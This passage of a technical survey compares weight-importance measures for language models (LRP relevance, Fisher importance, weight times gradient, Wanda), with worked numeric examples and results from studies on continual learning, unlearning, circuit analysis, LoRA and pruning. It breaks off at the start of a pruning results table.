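Comparing an LRP map with a weight-times-gradient map can therefore identify, with little compute, weights that lower a logit only by enlarging the divisor.

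### How accurate is "gradient-free"?

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), an early paper on image networks, states that LRP, unlike the backward pass of training, "does not use gradients". This is true of the basic rule for weighted sums, which needs no loss or derivative.

The relevance scores are related to gradients. In a ReLU network they are weight times gradient, and AttnLRP's softmax rule contains the derivative of the softmax. For other networks, it is fair to say, as Ancona and colleagues do, that LRP counts as a gradient method only for certain activation functions.

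Although LRP is called "gradient-free", it still needs a backward pass and the memory that goes with it. It is usually implemented as an altered backward pass. Lee and colleagues explain that even DynamicLRP, which applies explicit rules to each operation, follows the graph that the software builds for computing gradients. Wanda needs neither the backward pass nor the memory for it, so it is the only score compared here that is gradient-free in every sense.

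### Fisher importance fades as the model becomes confident

Relevance usually starts from a logit, while Fisher importance depends on probabilities, and this matters more than the choice between ratios and derivatives. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ be the probability of "yes" in the small network, and let $g$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to some weight. The gradient of the log probability is $(1-p)g$ for "yes" and $-pg$ for "no". Weighting the squares by the probabilities of the two answers gives

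$$F = p\,(1-p)^2g^2 + (1-p)\,p^2g^2 = p\,(1-p)\,g^2 .$$

At an output of 2, $p$ is 0.881 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.105. The weight from $h_1$ to the output has a gradient of 3, so its Fisher importance is 0.945.

Multiplying both output weights by 5 raises the output to 10 and $p$ to 0.99995. The gradient for the weight from $h_1$ is still 3, but its Fisher importance drops by a factor of about two thousand, to about 0.0004, while its relevance rises from 3 to 15. Deleting the weight moves the output from 2 to −1 before the change and from 10 to −5 after it. The answer flips from "yes" to "no" in both cases, so it still depends on the weight despite the drop in Fisher importance.

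The Fisher ranking changes too. Larger output weights multiply the gradients of the first-layer weights by 5, so the weight from $x_2$ to $h_1$ now has a Fisher importance of 0.0045, eleven times that of the weight from $h_1$ to the output, which used to rank first. Relevance grows fivefold for every weight, so its ranking stays the same.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traces the poor results of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to this effect. EWC trains a model on a new task while penalising changes to weights with high Fisher importance for old tasks. It computes this importance on the training examples after training on a task, so the model is usually confident and often right. For the weights that produce the logit of class $k$, the score contains the factor $(p_k-y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.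 When the model is right and confident, this factor is close to zero for every class.

Their formula uses only the correct answer, which makes the problem worse. In the small network, if "yes" is the correct answer, the weight from $h_1$ gets a score of $(1-p)^2g^2$. This score is 0.13 at an output of 2 but only 0.00000002 at an output of 10, where the full definition gives 0.0004.

Their remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit, but only while computing the importance. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake, which produces a large gradient. In the small network, the reversed score for the weight from $h_1$ is $p^2g^2$, or 6.98 at an output of 2 and 9.00 at an output of 10. At high confidence, this score approaches the squared gradient of the logit itself, so reversing the logits brings Fisher importance closer to LRP's usual starting point.

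A table in the supplement to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* gives the importance of final-layer weights in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. It uses only examples from class 2 and adds up the scores of the weights for each class. Memory Aware Synapses, a related method, measures how strongly each weight affects the overall size of the logits.

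| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, as in EWC | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.219 | 0.136 | 0.018 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 14.44 | 8.53 | 25.48 | 10.26 | 18.08 |
| Fisher with reversed logits | 5.30 | 6.55 | 41.38 | 2.51 | 11.12 |

Memory Aware Synapses avoids the vanishing scores but protects weights for other classes almost as much as those for the correct class. Liu and Chang attribute this to large negative logits, which add to the logits' overall size but hardly affect the probabilities. Reversing the logits raises the score of the correct class by a factor of 189. It raised EWC's final accuracy from 11.44 to 66.18 percent in the image test with the largest gain in percentage points.

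The table also suggests that the remedy changes the size of the scores more than their pattern. Within these five classes, the correct class holds 56 percent of the ordinary Fisher importance and 62 percent of the reversed importance. A stronger penalty could make up for scores that are uniformly too small, but not for differences in confidence, which make scores small on some examples or tasks and large on others.

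Reversal has its own weakness when there are many classes. The reversed probabilities must add up to 1, so when the correct class has almost none, the wrong classes share nearly all of it. Liu and Chang argue that the wrong classes get small reversed probabilities, but a single wrong class can get a large one. With logits of 10, 0 and −10, the class at −10 gets a reversed probability of 0.99995, and its weights receive the same factor as those of the correct class. Reversal works as intended only if many wrong classes share the probability. A language model has tens of thousands of wrong tokens, but a few could have much lower logits than the rest and take most of the reversed probability.

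### Five ways to estimate Fisher importance

Two studies that report "Fisher importance" may have computed different things. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of computing it in EWC. One test split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another set of small images, into five tasks of two classes each. The times below show how much longer training took than in a run with no protection.

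| Version | What it computes | Final accuracy (%) | Added time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every possible answer for every training example | 84.9 | 345 |
| Exact on a subset | Every possible answer for 500 examples | 84.6 | 41 |
| Sampled | One answer per example, drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.8 | 190 |
| Empirical | Only the correct answer | 83.3 | 190 |
| Batched | Only the correct answer, with gradients added over batches before squaring | 83.4 | 40 |
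| No protection | | 69.5 | 0 |

van de Ven recommends the exact version and, if time is short, fewer examples instead of a cruder formula. The accuracy advantage is small, though. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the exact version leads the empirical one by only 1.6. On an easier set of handwritten digits, all five versions ended within 0.2 points of each other.

On the digits, the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude higher than the exact version to do well. A strength copied from a study that used another version could therefore protect the old tasks far too little or far too much.

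The batched version is probably the most common because PyTorch, the standard software, returns the combined gradient of a batch and not one gradient per example. When gradients are added before squaring, those from different examples can cancel. If a weight's gradient is 3 on one example and −3 on another, the average square is 9, but the square of the sum is zero. Van de Ven lists PyCIL, the library Liu and Chang used for their experiments, among those that work this way, and Liu and Chang's pseudocode also squares the gradient of a whole batch. Some of the problems they fixed may therefore come from the approximation and not from Fisher importance itself. They did not compare their remedy with the exact version.

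For a language model, computing Fisher importance exactly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Sampling one next token from the model's own probabilities is practical and correct on average, but it is noisy when the model is confident. In the small network, when the output is 2, the weight from $h_1$ scores 0.13 if the sample is "yes" and 6.98 if it is "no". "No" is sampled only 12 percent of the time but accounts for almost 90 percent of the average score. With a few dozen examples, the score therefore depends heavily on how many unlikely answers are sampled.

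Anyone who trained the model may already have a substitute for Fisher importance that takes little extra computation. Common optimisers keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient to set the size of its updates. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used this average in place of Fisher importance in EWC. The average did slightly better than the Fisher estimate in all three continual-learning set-ups, and both did much better than a penalty that treated all weights alike. The average reflects the data from the latest part of training, so it suits a copy fine-tuned on one task better than a general model. Developers also rarely publish it with the weights.

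### What squaring does

Squaring a single gradient doesn't change the ranking of weights by gradient size, but it exaggerates the differences. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. To make a model forget certain data, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those data alone and subtracted the resulting change from the full model's weights. A plain subtraction also damages knowledge that should stay, so they multiplied each weight's change by

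$$\frac{|g_{\text{forget}}|^{\tau}}{|g_{\text{forget}}|^{\tau}+|g_{\text{retain}}|^{\tau}},$$

where the two gradients come from the loss on the data to forget and on the data to keep. An exponent of 1 compares gradient sizes, and an exponent of 2 compares squared gradients, which they call the Fisher version. If a weight's gradients are 3 on the data to forget and 1 on the data to keep, the factor is 0.75 without squaring and 0.9 with it. If the gradients are the other way round, the factors are 0.25 and 0.1. Cai and colleagues prove that squaring always moves the factor away from one half and towards 0 or 1.

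The tests of both versions used question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors. The table gives averages for Llama-3.2-1B over three tasks, in which the model had to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. Forget quality is 0 for a model that never saw the data to be forgotten, and lower values are worse. The other columns show how much of the original answers the model can still reproduce.

| | Forget quality | Data to forget (lower is better) | Data to keep (higher is better) |
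|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | −6.17 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Gradient size | −0.69 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| Squared gradient | −0.87 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

Squaring preserved more of the knowledge the model should keep, but erased a little less of the knowledge it should lose. The 3B model showed the same trade-off. Weighting the parameters, with or without squaring, worked far better than plain subtraction, and the choice of exponent mattered much less. No exponent from 0 to 8 gave a clearly better compromise than 1 or 2.

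These formulas combine the gradients over the whole data set before squaring. Fisher importance, by definition, squares each example's gradient before averaging, which can also change the ranking. A weight with gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four examples has a mean absolute gradient of 1 and a mean squared gradient of 4. A weight with a gradient of 1.5 on every example has a mean absolute gradient of 1.5 and a mean squared gradient of 2.25. Fisher importance ranks the first weight higher because of one example. This can be what an engineer wants when protecting rare abilities, but it also makes the score sensitive to outliers.

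### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta and colleagues define the weight-adjusted gradient of a parameter $\theta_i$ as

$$\text{WAG}_i = -\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. This is weight times gradient with the sign reversed, so a positive score predicts that deleting the parameter would raise the loss. Pruning methods have used the same product for decades, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is a theorem about its meaning and a study of the few weights it ranks at the extremes.

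The theorem replaces each parameter by the logarithm of its size, $u_i = \log|\theta_i|$. Adding a small amount to $u_i$ multiplies the parameter by a factor slightly above 1, so $\partial\theta_i/\partial u_i = \theta_i$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = -\text{WAG}_i .$$

Weight times gradient is the gradient with respect to the logarithm of the weight's magnitude. Datta and colleagues also prove that if many parameters change by small percentages at once, the most damaging combination changes each one by a percentage proportional to its score.

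The logarithmic scale gives weight times gradient an advantage over saliency and Fisher importance. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 5 and dividing its outgoing weight by 5 does not change the network's output. Doing this to $h_1$ in the small network has the following effects on two weights.

| | $h_1$ to output, before and after | $x_2$ to $h_1$, before and after |
|---|---|---|
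| Relevance, or logit weight times gradient | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Gradient size | 3 and 15 | 2 and 0.4 |
| Fisher | 0.945 and 23.6 | 0.420 and 0.017 |
| Wanda | 3 and 3 | 2 and 10 |

In Llama, scaling up one matrix and scaling down another by the same factor can leave the model's output unchanged. This works for the value and output matrices of an attention head, and for the ungated first matrix of a feed-forward network and its last matrix. Only relevance and weight times gradient are unaffected by this rescaling. Rankings across layers by saliency, Fisher importance or Wanda therefore depend partly on how training happened to divide the scale between matrices.

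Weight-adjusted gradients share the main weakness of Fisher importance because they are computed from the loss. With "yes" as the correct answer in the small network, each score is the weight's relevance multiplied by $1-p$. At an output of 2, the weight from $h_1$ scores 0.36, but deleting it would raise the loss by 1.19. When the output weights are five times larger, the score drops to 0.0007 while the rise in loss grows to 5.0. For this weight, the logit version correctly predicts how far the output would fall in both cases, by 3 and by 15.

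For a single example in such a network, the factor $1-p$ is the same for all weights, so weight-adjusted gradients and relevance rank the weights identically. When averaged over examples, the loss version gives more influence to examples the model is unsure about.

### What each score costs

Weight times gradient of the same logit is the fairest baseline for an LRP map. It needs the same passes but no special rules, so if both maps do equally well in a removal test, the rules have added nothing. Wanda is the baseline for compute. Hatefi and colleagues measured both methods on TinyLlama and found that Wanda took about a fifth of LRP's time per example. With LRP, a single 2,048-token example did not fit on one of their 40-gigabyte graphics cards. The table's unmeasured entries follow from the number of passes.

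| Score | What it measures | What it needs | Cost per 2,048-token example on TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP) | Contribution to a chosen output | Forward pass and altered backward pass, with rules for each type of operation | About 5 s and 60 GB |
| Gradient size | Sensitivity to absolute changes | Forward and backward pass | Not measured; similar number of passes to LRP |
| Weight times gradient | Sensitivity to relative changes; estimated effect of removal | Forward and backward pass | Not measured; similar number of passes to LRP |
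| Fisher, sampled or empirical | Sensitivity of the predicted probabilities | Forward and backward pass for each example separately; a sampled or correct answer | Not measured; similar number of passes to LRP |
| Fisher, exact | Sensitivity of the predicted probabilities | A backward pass for every possible answer | Impractical with a full vocabulary |
| Wanda | Contribution to the next unit only | Forward pass | About 1 s and 5 GB |

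## Building importance maps and comparing tasks

Relevance propagation scores every weight once per example, so 100 examples give each weight 100 scores. The importance map combines these into one number per weight. The method of combining them affects which weights rank highest, and it can make two tasks look more alike or more different than they are.

### Averaging over examples

Positive and negative scores cancel in the plain average that Hatefi and colleagues use. Averaging absolute values avoids this. Liu and colleagues average only each weight's $K$ largest scores from the examples that the model answered correctly. The table shows the results of all three methods for four made-up weights, with 100 examples and $K = 5$.

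| Scores on 100 examples | Signed average | Absolute average | Average of the 5 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on all 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 on 5, 0 on 95 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 on 50, −0.5 on 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on 5, −0.5 on 95 | −0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weight in the third row is active on every example but helps on only half of them. In the task about Anna and Tom, a weight that always favours the name mentioned first would behave this way if that name were correct in half the sentences. Its signed average of zero is right if the map is meant to show what solves the task, and its absolute average of 0.5 is right if the map is meant to show what is active during it.

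Keeping the largest scores moves the weight in the second row from far below the first to far above it. This can help protect a skill. If a weight matters only for the five meeting summaries that contain dates, a plain average would give it a very low score, and later training could overwrite it. But keeping the largest scores also gives the weight in the fourth row a score of 0.5, even though that weight worked against the output on 95 of the 100 examples.

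The largest scores are also the most affected by chance. Suppose a weight has no role in a task and its scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 examples, its signed average will typically be about 0.1 away from zero, while its five largest scores will average about 2.0. With 1,000 examples, the signed average shrinks to about 0.03, but the average of the five largest grows to about 2.9. A task with more correct answers therefore gets higher scores even for weights that play no role in it. Using the same number of examples for every task removes this difference, but not the noise.

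### Rescaling each example

Before averaging, Liu and colleagues rescale the scores from each example $x$:

$$\hat{R}_w(x) = \text{sign}\big(R_w(x)\big)\,\frac{\log\big(1+|R_w(x)|\big)}{\max_v \log\big(1+|R_v(x)|\big)+\epsilon} .$$

The maximum runs over all the weights $v$ in the same block, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rescaled values lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling preserves the order of the weights within a block for each example, so it affects the map only by changing how examples combine and how blocks compare.

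Taking $\log(1+r)$ compresses large differences only when the raw scores are large, because $\log(1+r)$ is almost equal to $r$ when $r$ is small. If the largest score in a block is 1, a score of 0.001 becomes $0.0009995/0.6931$, or about 0.0014, compared with 0.001 if the scores were simply divided by the maximum.

| Largest score in the block | Rescaled value of a score 1,000 times smaller | Rescaled value of a score 10 times smaller |
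|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

A block of Llama-3.2-3B has roughly 100 million weights. If they share a logit of 20, the average score is about 0.0000002. Cancelling terms can make individual scores much larger, but for most weights the logarithm probably changes the score very little, and the formula amounts to dividing by the maximum. The amount of compression also depends on the scale of the raw scores, which changes if the backward pass starts from 1 instead of from the logit, or uses full shares instead of half-shares.

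Dividing by the maximum stops examples with large logits from dominating the average, but it also lets one extreme score shrink all the others in its block. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.26 if the largest score in the block is 1, but only 0.08 if the largest is 10. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, or by a high percentile, would be less sensitive to one outlier.

### Ranking within a row, a matrix or the whole model

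To turn a map into a list of important weights, someone has to decide which weights to rank against each other. The next table shows two small matrices, each feeding two units, and the scores that remain if an engineer keeps half of the weights.

| Weights feeding | Scores | Ranked within each row | Ranked within each matrix | Ranked over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, unit 1 | 9, 8 | 9 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
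| Matrix 1, unit 2 | 1, 0.5 | 1 | none | 1, 0.5 |
| Matrix 2, unit 1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 | none |
| Matrix 2, unit 2 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | none | none |

Ranking within rows leaves every unit with some input, which makes it a safe choice for compression. Hatefi and colleagues adopted it because ranking within layers or over the whole model had given worse results in earlier work on Wanda. But it can't show where a task's weights are concentrated, since every row keeps the same number of weights. Any claim that they are concentrated in certain layers needs a ranking over the whole model.

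Such a ranking depends heavily on how relevance is spread across matrices. When Hatefi and colleagues ordered the 154 linear layers of TinyLlama by average LRP importance on general web text, the last matrix of the final feed-forward network ranked highest and the key matrix of the first block ranked lowest. A list drawn from the whole model will contain many weights from the highest-ranked matrices, whatever the task.

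### Overlap, rank correlation and concentration

The overlap between top lists, used earlier to compare rule sets, also works for comparing tasks. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the $k$ highest-scoring weights in each map, the top-k overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{k} .$$

The overlap expected by chance equals the fraction of all weights in each set, which is 1 percent for top 1 percent lists. Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights that appear in at least one of the sets. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 50 percent corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33, and the chance level for 1 percent sets is about 0.005.

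The 1 percent chance level is too low when weights are ranked across the whole model. If both maps take all their top weights from the same tenth of the model, because those matrices score highly on any text, random choice within that tenth would already give an overlap of 10 percent. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same number of weights from each matrix as the real sets. This baseline still misses some shared structure. For example, an input activation that is large on every text raises the scores of all the weights it multiplies. Comparing each task's map with a map computed on unrelated text would reveal such effects.

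Rank correlation uses all the weights, not just the top ones. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rank correlation can be low when top-k overlap is high, and vice versa. If two maps have exactly the same top 1 percent but order all the other weights independently, their rank correlation is only about 0.03. If they agree only on which half of the weights scores above the median, the correlation is 0.75, but their top 1 percent sets share only about 2 percent of their members. Overlap is usually more relevant for locating a task's weights.

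Concentration describes a single map. It is the share of the total absolute score that the top weights hold:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\sum_{w \in S}|R_w|}{\sum_{w}|R_w|} .$$

If every weight had the same score, the top 1 percent of weights would hold 1 percent of the total. That share rises to 3.6 percent if the scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and to about 7 percent if each score is the product of two such draws. Relevance scores are also products of several quantities, so some concentration is expected even without any task-specific structure.

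Liu and colleagues measured concentration layer by layer. In GPT-2, the later blocks relied on a smaller subset of their weights than the earlier ones, and the size of this difference varied between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, concentration in the thin LoRA matrices added to the query and value projections rose in the upper layers for some matrices and stayed flat for others. The researchers conclude that protecting a small number of weights could preserve a model's ability to do a task.

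The rise in concentration towards later layers may partly come from LRP itself. In the final feed-forward network, relevance hasn't yet spread beyond the last token, so each weight's score comes from a single token. In earlier blocks, each score adds up contributions from many tokens, which tends to even the scores out. Measuring concentration on ordinary text would show whether the same rise appears without the task.

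### Comparing summarisation with code completion

Liu and colleagues motivate their method with the comparison mentioned earlier, in which they used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B on summarising and code completion. The two tasks shared few of their most important weights when each had its own copy of the model, but more when a single model was trained on summarising and then on code. Rank correlation showed the same pattern as overlap. They infer that different tasks rely on different weights, and that learning the second task is likely to change weights that matter for the first.

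The results don't establish either point, because the comparison between separate copies changes the model as well as the task.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained copies, each scored on its own task | Task and training run | Low overlap |
| One model trained on both tasks in turn, scored on each | Task | Higher overlap |
| Two copies trained on the same task with different random seeds | Training run | Not reported |
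| One model scored on two halves of the same task's examples | Examples | Not reported |
| The original model, scored on both tasks | Task | Not reported |

The overlap may have risen in the second comparison only because both maps describe the same model. The low overlap between summarising and code suggests that the tasks use different weights only if two copies trained on the same task with different seeds have a high overlap.

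Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, ran a control of this kind for a related question. They recorded which weights changed when they fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning, and repeated the training with another seed. Each run changed about 36.7 percent of the weights, so two unrelated runs would overlap by 36.7 percent. The actual overlap was 60.5 percent. To put results with different chance levels on one scale, one can calculate how far the overlap has moved from chance towards complete agreement:

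$$\frac{0.605 - 0.367}{1 - 0.367} \approx 0.38 .$$

This run-to-run agreement is well above chance but far from complete, so overlap between two tasks should be compared with the overlap between two seeds, not with 100 percent. The figure doesn't transfer to Liu and colleagues' experiment, because it concerns changes to weights rather than their importance and comes from training that updated the full weights instead of a LoRA.

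The claim about interference also needs a different test. The second comparison uses scores taken after the model has learned both tasks, when training on code may already have changed how it summarises. A direct test would score each weight's relevance to summarising before code training starts, then check whether the highest-scoring weights change more than the others during that training.

### LoRA entries don't correspond between runs

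Low overlap between LoRA matrices can occur even if two copies compute exactly the same function, because many different pairs of thin matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ have the same product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second pair only swaps the columns of $M_1$ and the rows of $M_2$, but every entry that is nonzero in the first pair is zero in the second. LRP gives a weight of zero a relevance of zero, so the important entries of the two pairs don't overlap. More generally, multiplying $M_1$ on the right by any invertible matrix $G$ of matching size and $M_2$ on the left by $G^{-1}$ leaves their product unchanged, because $(M_1G)(G^{-1}M_2) = M_1M_2$.

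Training does produce such differences. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, with LoRA. When they trained on one task from five random starting points, the first matrices differed but the second were similar. When they trained on four tasks from the same starting point, the pattern reversed. So the first matrix mostly reflects its random starting values, and the second reflects the task.

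*IPA* (2025) found the same for the first matrices on 27 reasoning tasks. When runs shared a seed, these matrices stayed close to their starting values and varied little from task to task. The amount of overlap between two runs' first matrices could therefore just reflect whether the runs shared a seed.

The second matrices are more informative about the task, but entries in the same position need not correspond either. Zhu and colleagues measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which can give two matrices a high score even if their large entries are in different places. They also show that if the number of directions in which a layer's inputs vary is no greater than the LoRA's rank, even a random first matrix can give exactly the same output with a suitable second one.

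This objection doesn't apply to the original weights, which occupy the same positions in every copy, or to weights with the update merged into them. Comparisons between separately trained copies should use one of these two.

Whether tasks look different can also depend on the importance measure. Earlier work on the Mistral model measured the importance of whole layers with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the vectors entering and leaving a layer, and concluded that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) re-examined this work using a measure based on accuracy and found that the importance of the same layers varied strongly between tasks.

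### Consistency and specificity of circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that together carry out a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether circuits are specific to their task and consistent, meaning that the same parts matter on most of the task's examples. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

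For each task, they scored the parts on 1,000 examples and included a part in the task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of them. This rule excludes parts that matter greatly in only 5 percent of the examples, whereas averaging the largest scores favours them. They did this separately for components (attention heads and whole feed-forward networks) and for single neurons.

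They also used two scoring methods. Relevance patching (RelP) is the LRP-based method described earlier. EAP-IG takes the difference between an activation's values on the original text and an altered text, and multiplies it by the average of five gradients taken between the two.

Each circuit was tested by removing it (setting it to zero) and measuring accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap in the table is the fall in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average fall after removing another task's circuit. Reuse is the share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit.

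| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra damage compared with a random set, as a share of original accuracy | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific. For example, removing the addition circuit could harm performance on science questions about as much as removing the science-question circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered only a small part of what mattered on any one example. Replacing activations with their average instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

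Reuse of 4 percent is low but not random. If each example's top 10 percent were chosen at random, almost certainly no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 examples. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits contained an average of about 2,200 of the model's 240,000 neurons.

The high overlap between component circuits is partly due to using whole components as the unit. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits contain about 23 components, nearly all of them feed-forward networks, and the model has only 26 such networks. Two random choices of 23 out of 26 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.79. The actual values for the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, so the overlap is weak evidence about the tasks. The circuits also leave too few feed-forward networks for a properly matched random set, which makes the extra damage of 0.56 hard to interpret for these models.

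The scoring method affected the circuit even more than the task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A new task's map can therefore be compared with a published one only if both use the same scoring method.

For indirect object identification, removing the neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy. Li and Subramani found a likely reason in a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own top 10 percent of features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the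 recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from example to example.

An averaged importance map could fail in the same way, by giving high scores to the weights that process the template and low scores to those that choose the answer. This favours keeping the largest scores, despite the noise. The study didn't score individual weights, so it is unknown whether they behave like neurons here. The study's tasks also have short answers, unlike summarising or writing code.

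### Why one weight can serve many tasks

Some operations are useful for almost any text. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 14 feed-forward networks and three attention heads. One of the heads directed 34 percent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 percent to the names in indirect object identification. It seems to retrieve the information relevant to the current task, so its weights could rank highly for both tasks even though the tasks are unrelated.

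Tasks can also share a format. The colour test and the science questions are both multiple choice, and their RelP component circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.46 to 0.86. A map of "science knowledge" made from such questions would include weights for matching an answer to the letter A, B, C or D.

Even unrelated features can share weights, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features as three directions:

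$$(1,\,0), \qquad (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The first neuron takes part in all three features, so a weight feeding it can receive relevance from three tasks that each use a different feature. Selecting individual weights can't cleanly separate the features, because they correspond to directions rather than individual neurons. Superposition works best when the features rarely occur together, since they slightly interfere with each other.

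High overlap therefore doesn't show that two tasks use the same procedure, and it isn't necessarily a fault in the map. Li and Subramani suggest that reusing general operations may even help models handle new tasks.

Tasks also differ in how well they can be separated. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. They used a stricter rule for these circuits, including a component only if it ranked highly on every example. For most tasks, the removal harmed other tasks at least as much as the target. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

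## Testing whether the selected parameters matter

If an importance map is accurate, the model should still perform the task after the lowest-scored weights are removed, but fail after the highest-scored ones are. This is easy to test because setting a weight to zero requires no training and can be undone.

### Deleting from both ends

Researchers delete more and more of the lowest-scored weights and record how many they can remove before the model fails at the task. They then restore the model and delete the highest-scored weights to see how few deletions make it fail. Both tests need examples that weren't used for scoring, and a good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

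| Without the lowest-scored weights | Without the highest-scored weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Task survives | Task fails | The map separates the weights the task needs from the rest |
| Task survives | Task survives | The highest-scored weights are enough for the task, but the model has other ways to do it |
| Task fails | Task fails | The map misses some weights that the task needs |
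| Task fails | Task survives | The ranking is wrong for this task |

Deleting any large set of weights does some harm, so the damage from deleting the selected weights needs to be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a random set with the same number of weights from each matrix, as recommended earlier for comparing maps. Without this matching, the selected set may do more damage only because it takes more weights from a sensitive matrix. If the selected set were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than all of 19 random sets.

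Beating random sets is weak evidence for LRP, because almost any sensible score would do so. In *Breach in the Shield* (2025), a model performed about as well after losing 5 percent of its parameters at random, while zeroing the 1 percent with the highest sensitivity scores damaged it. LRP's set therefore also has to beat equally large sets chosen by weight times gradient and by Wanda.

The other control is damage to other tasks. Accuracies on different tests aren't directly comparable because guessing gets some answers right. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* corrects for this with the score

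$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy after} - r,\ 0)}{\text{accuracy before} - r},$$

where $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means that the model now does no better than guessing, and a negative score means that it improved. The formula works only if the intact model beats guessing.

Correcting for guessing can change which task appears to suffer more. When Le and Li silenced the neurons they had selected for Vietnamese, accuracy fell by 10.6 points in English and 6.5 in Chinese. But the model was not much better than guessing in Chinese even before this. If all three tests have four options, the damage is 1 for Vietnamese, 0.67 for Chinese and 0.51 for English. Subtracting the average for Chinese and English from the Vietnamese score leaves a selective part of 0.41. One can compare this with the same figure for random sets of neurons.

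Fine-tuning a model after deleting parameters can hide the differences between rankings, so the test should come before any fine-tuning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance* removed a quarter of a model's layers and then fine-tuned it with LoRA. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, the model scored 60.5 when the layers were chosen by measured accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by cosine similarity. Removing layers at random also gave competitive results. The differences were clear when half of the layers were removed, with scores of 42.2 for measured accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random choice.

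### Pruning half of the weights

Hatefi and colleagues' pruning experiment tested the bottom of the ranking. Using scores from general web text, they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the weights in each matrix row of three Llama models, without fine-tuning. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests.

| | Intact model | LRP | Wanda | Weight size |
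|---|---|---|---|---|
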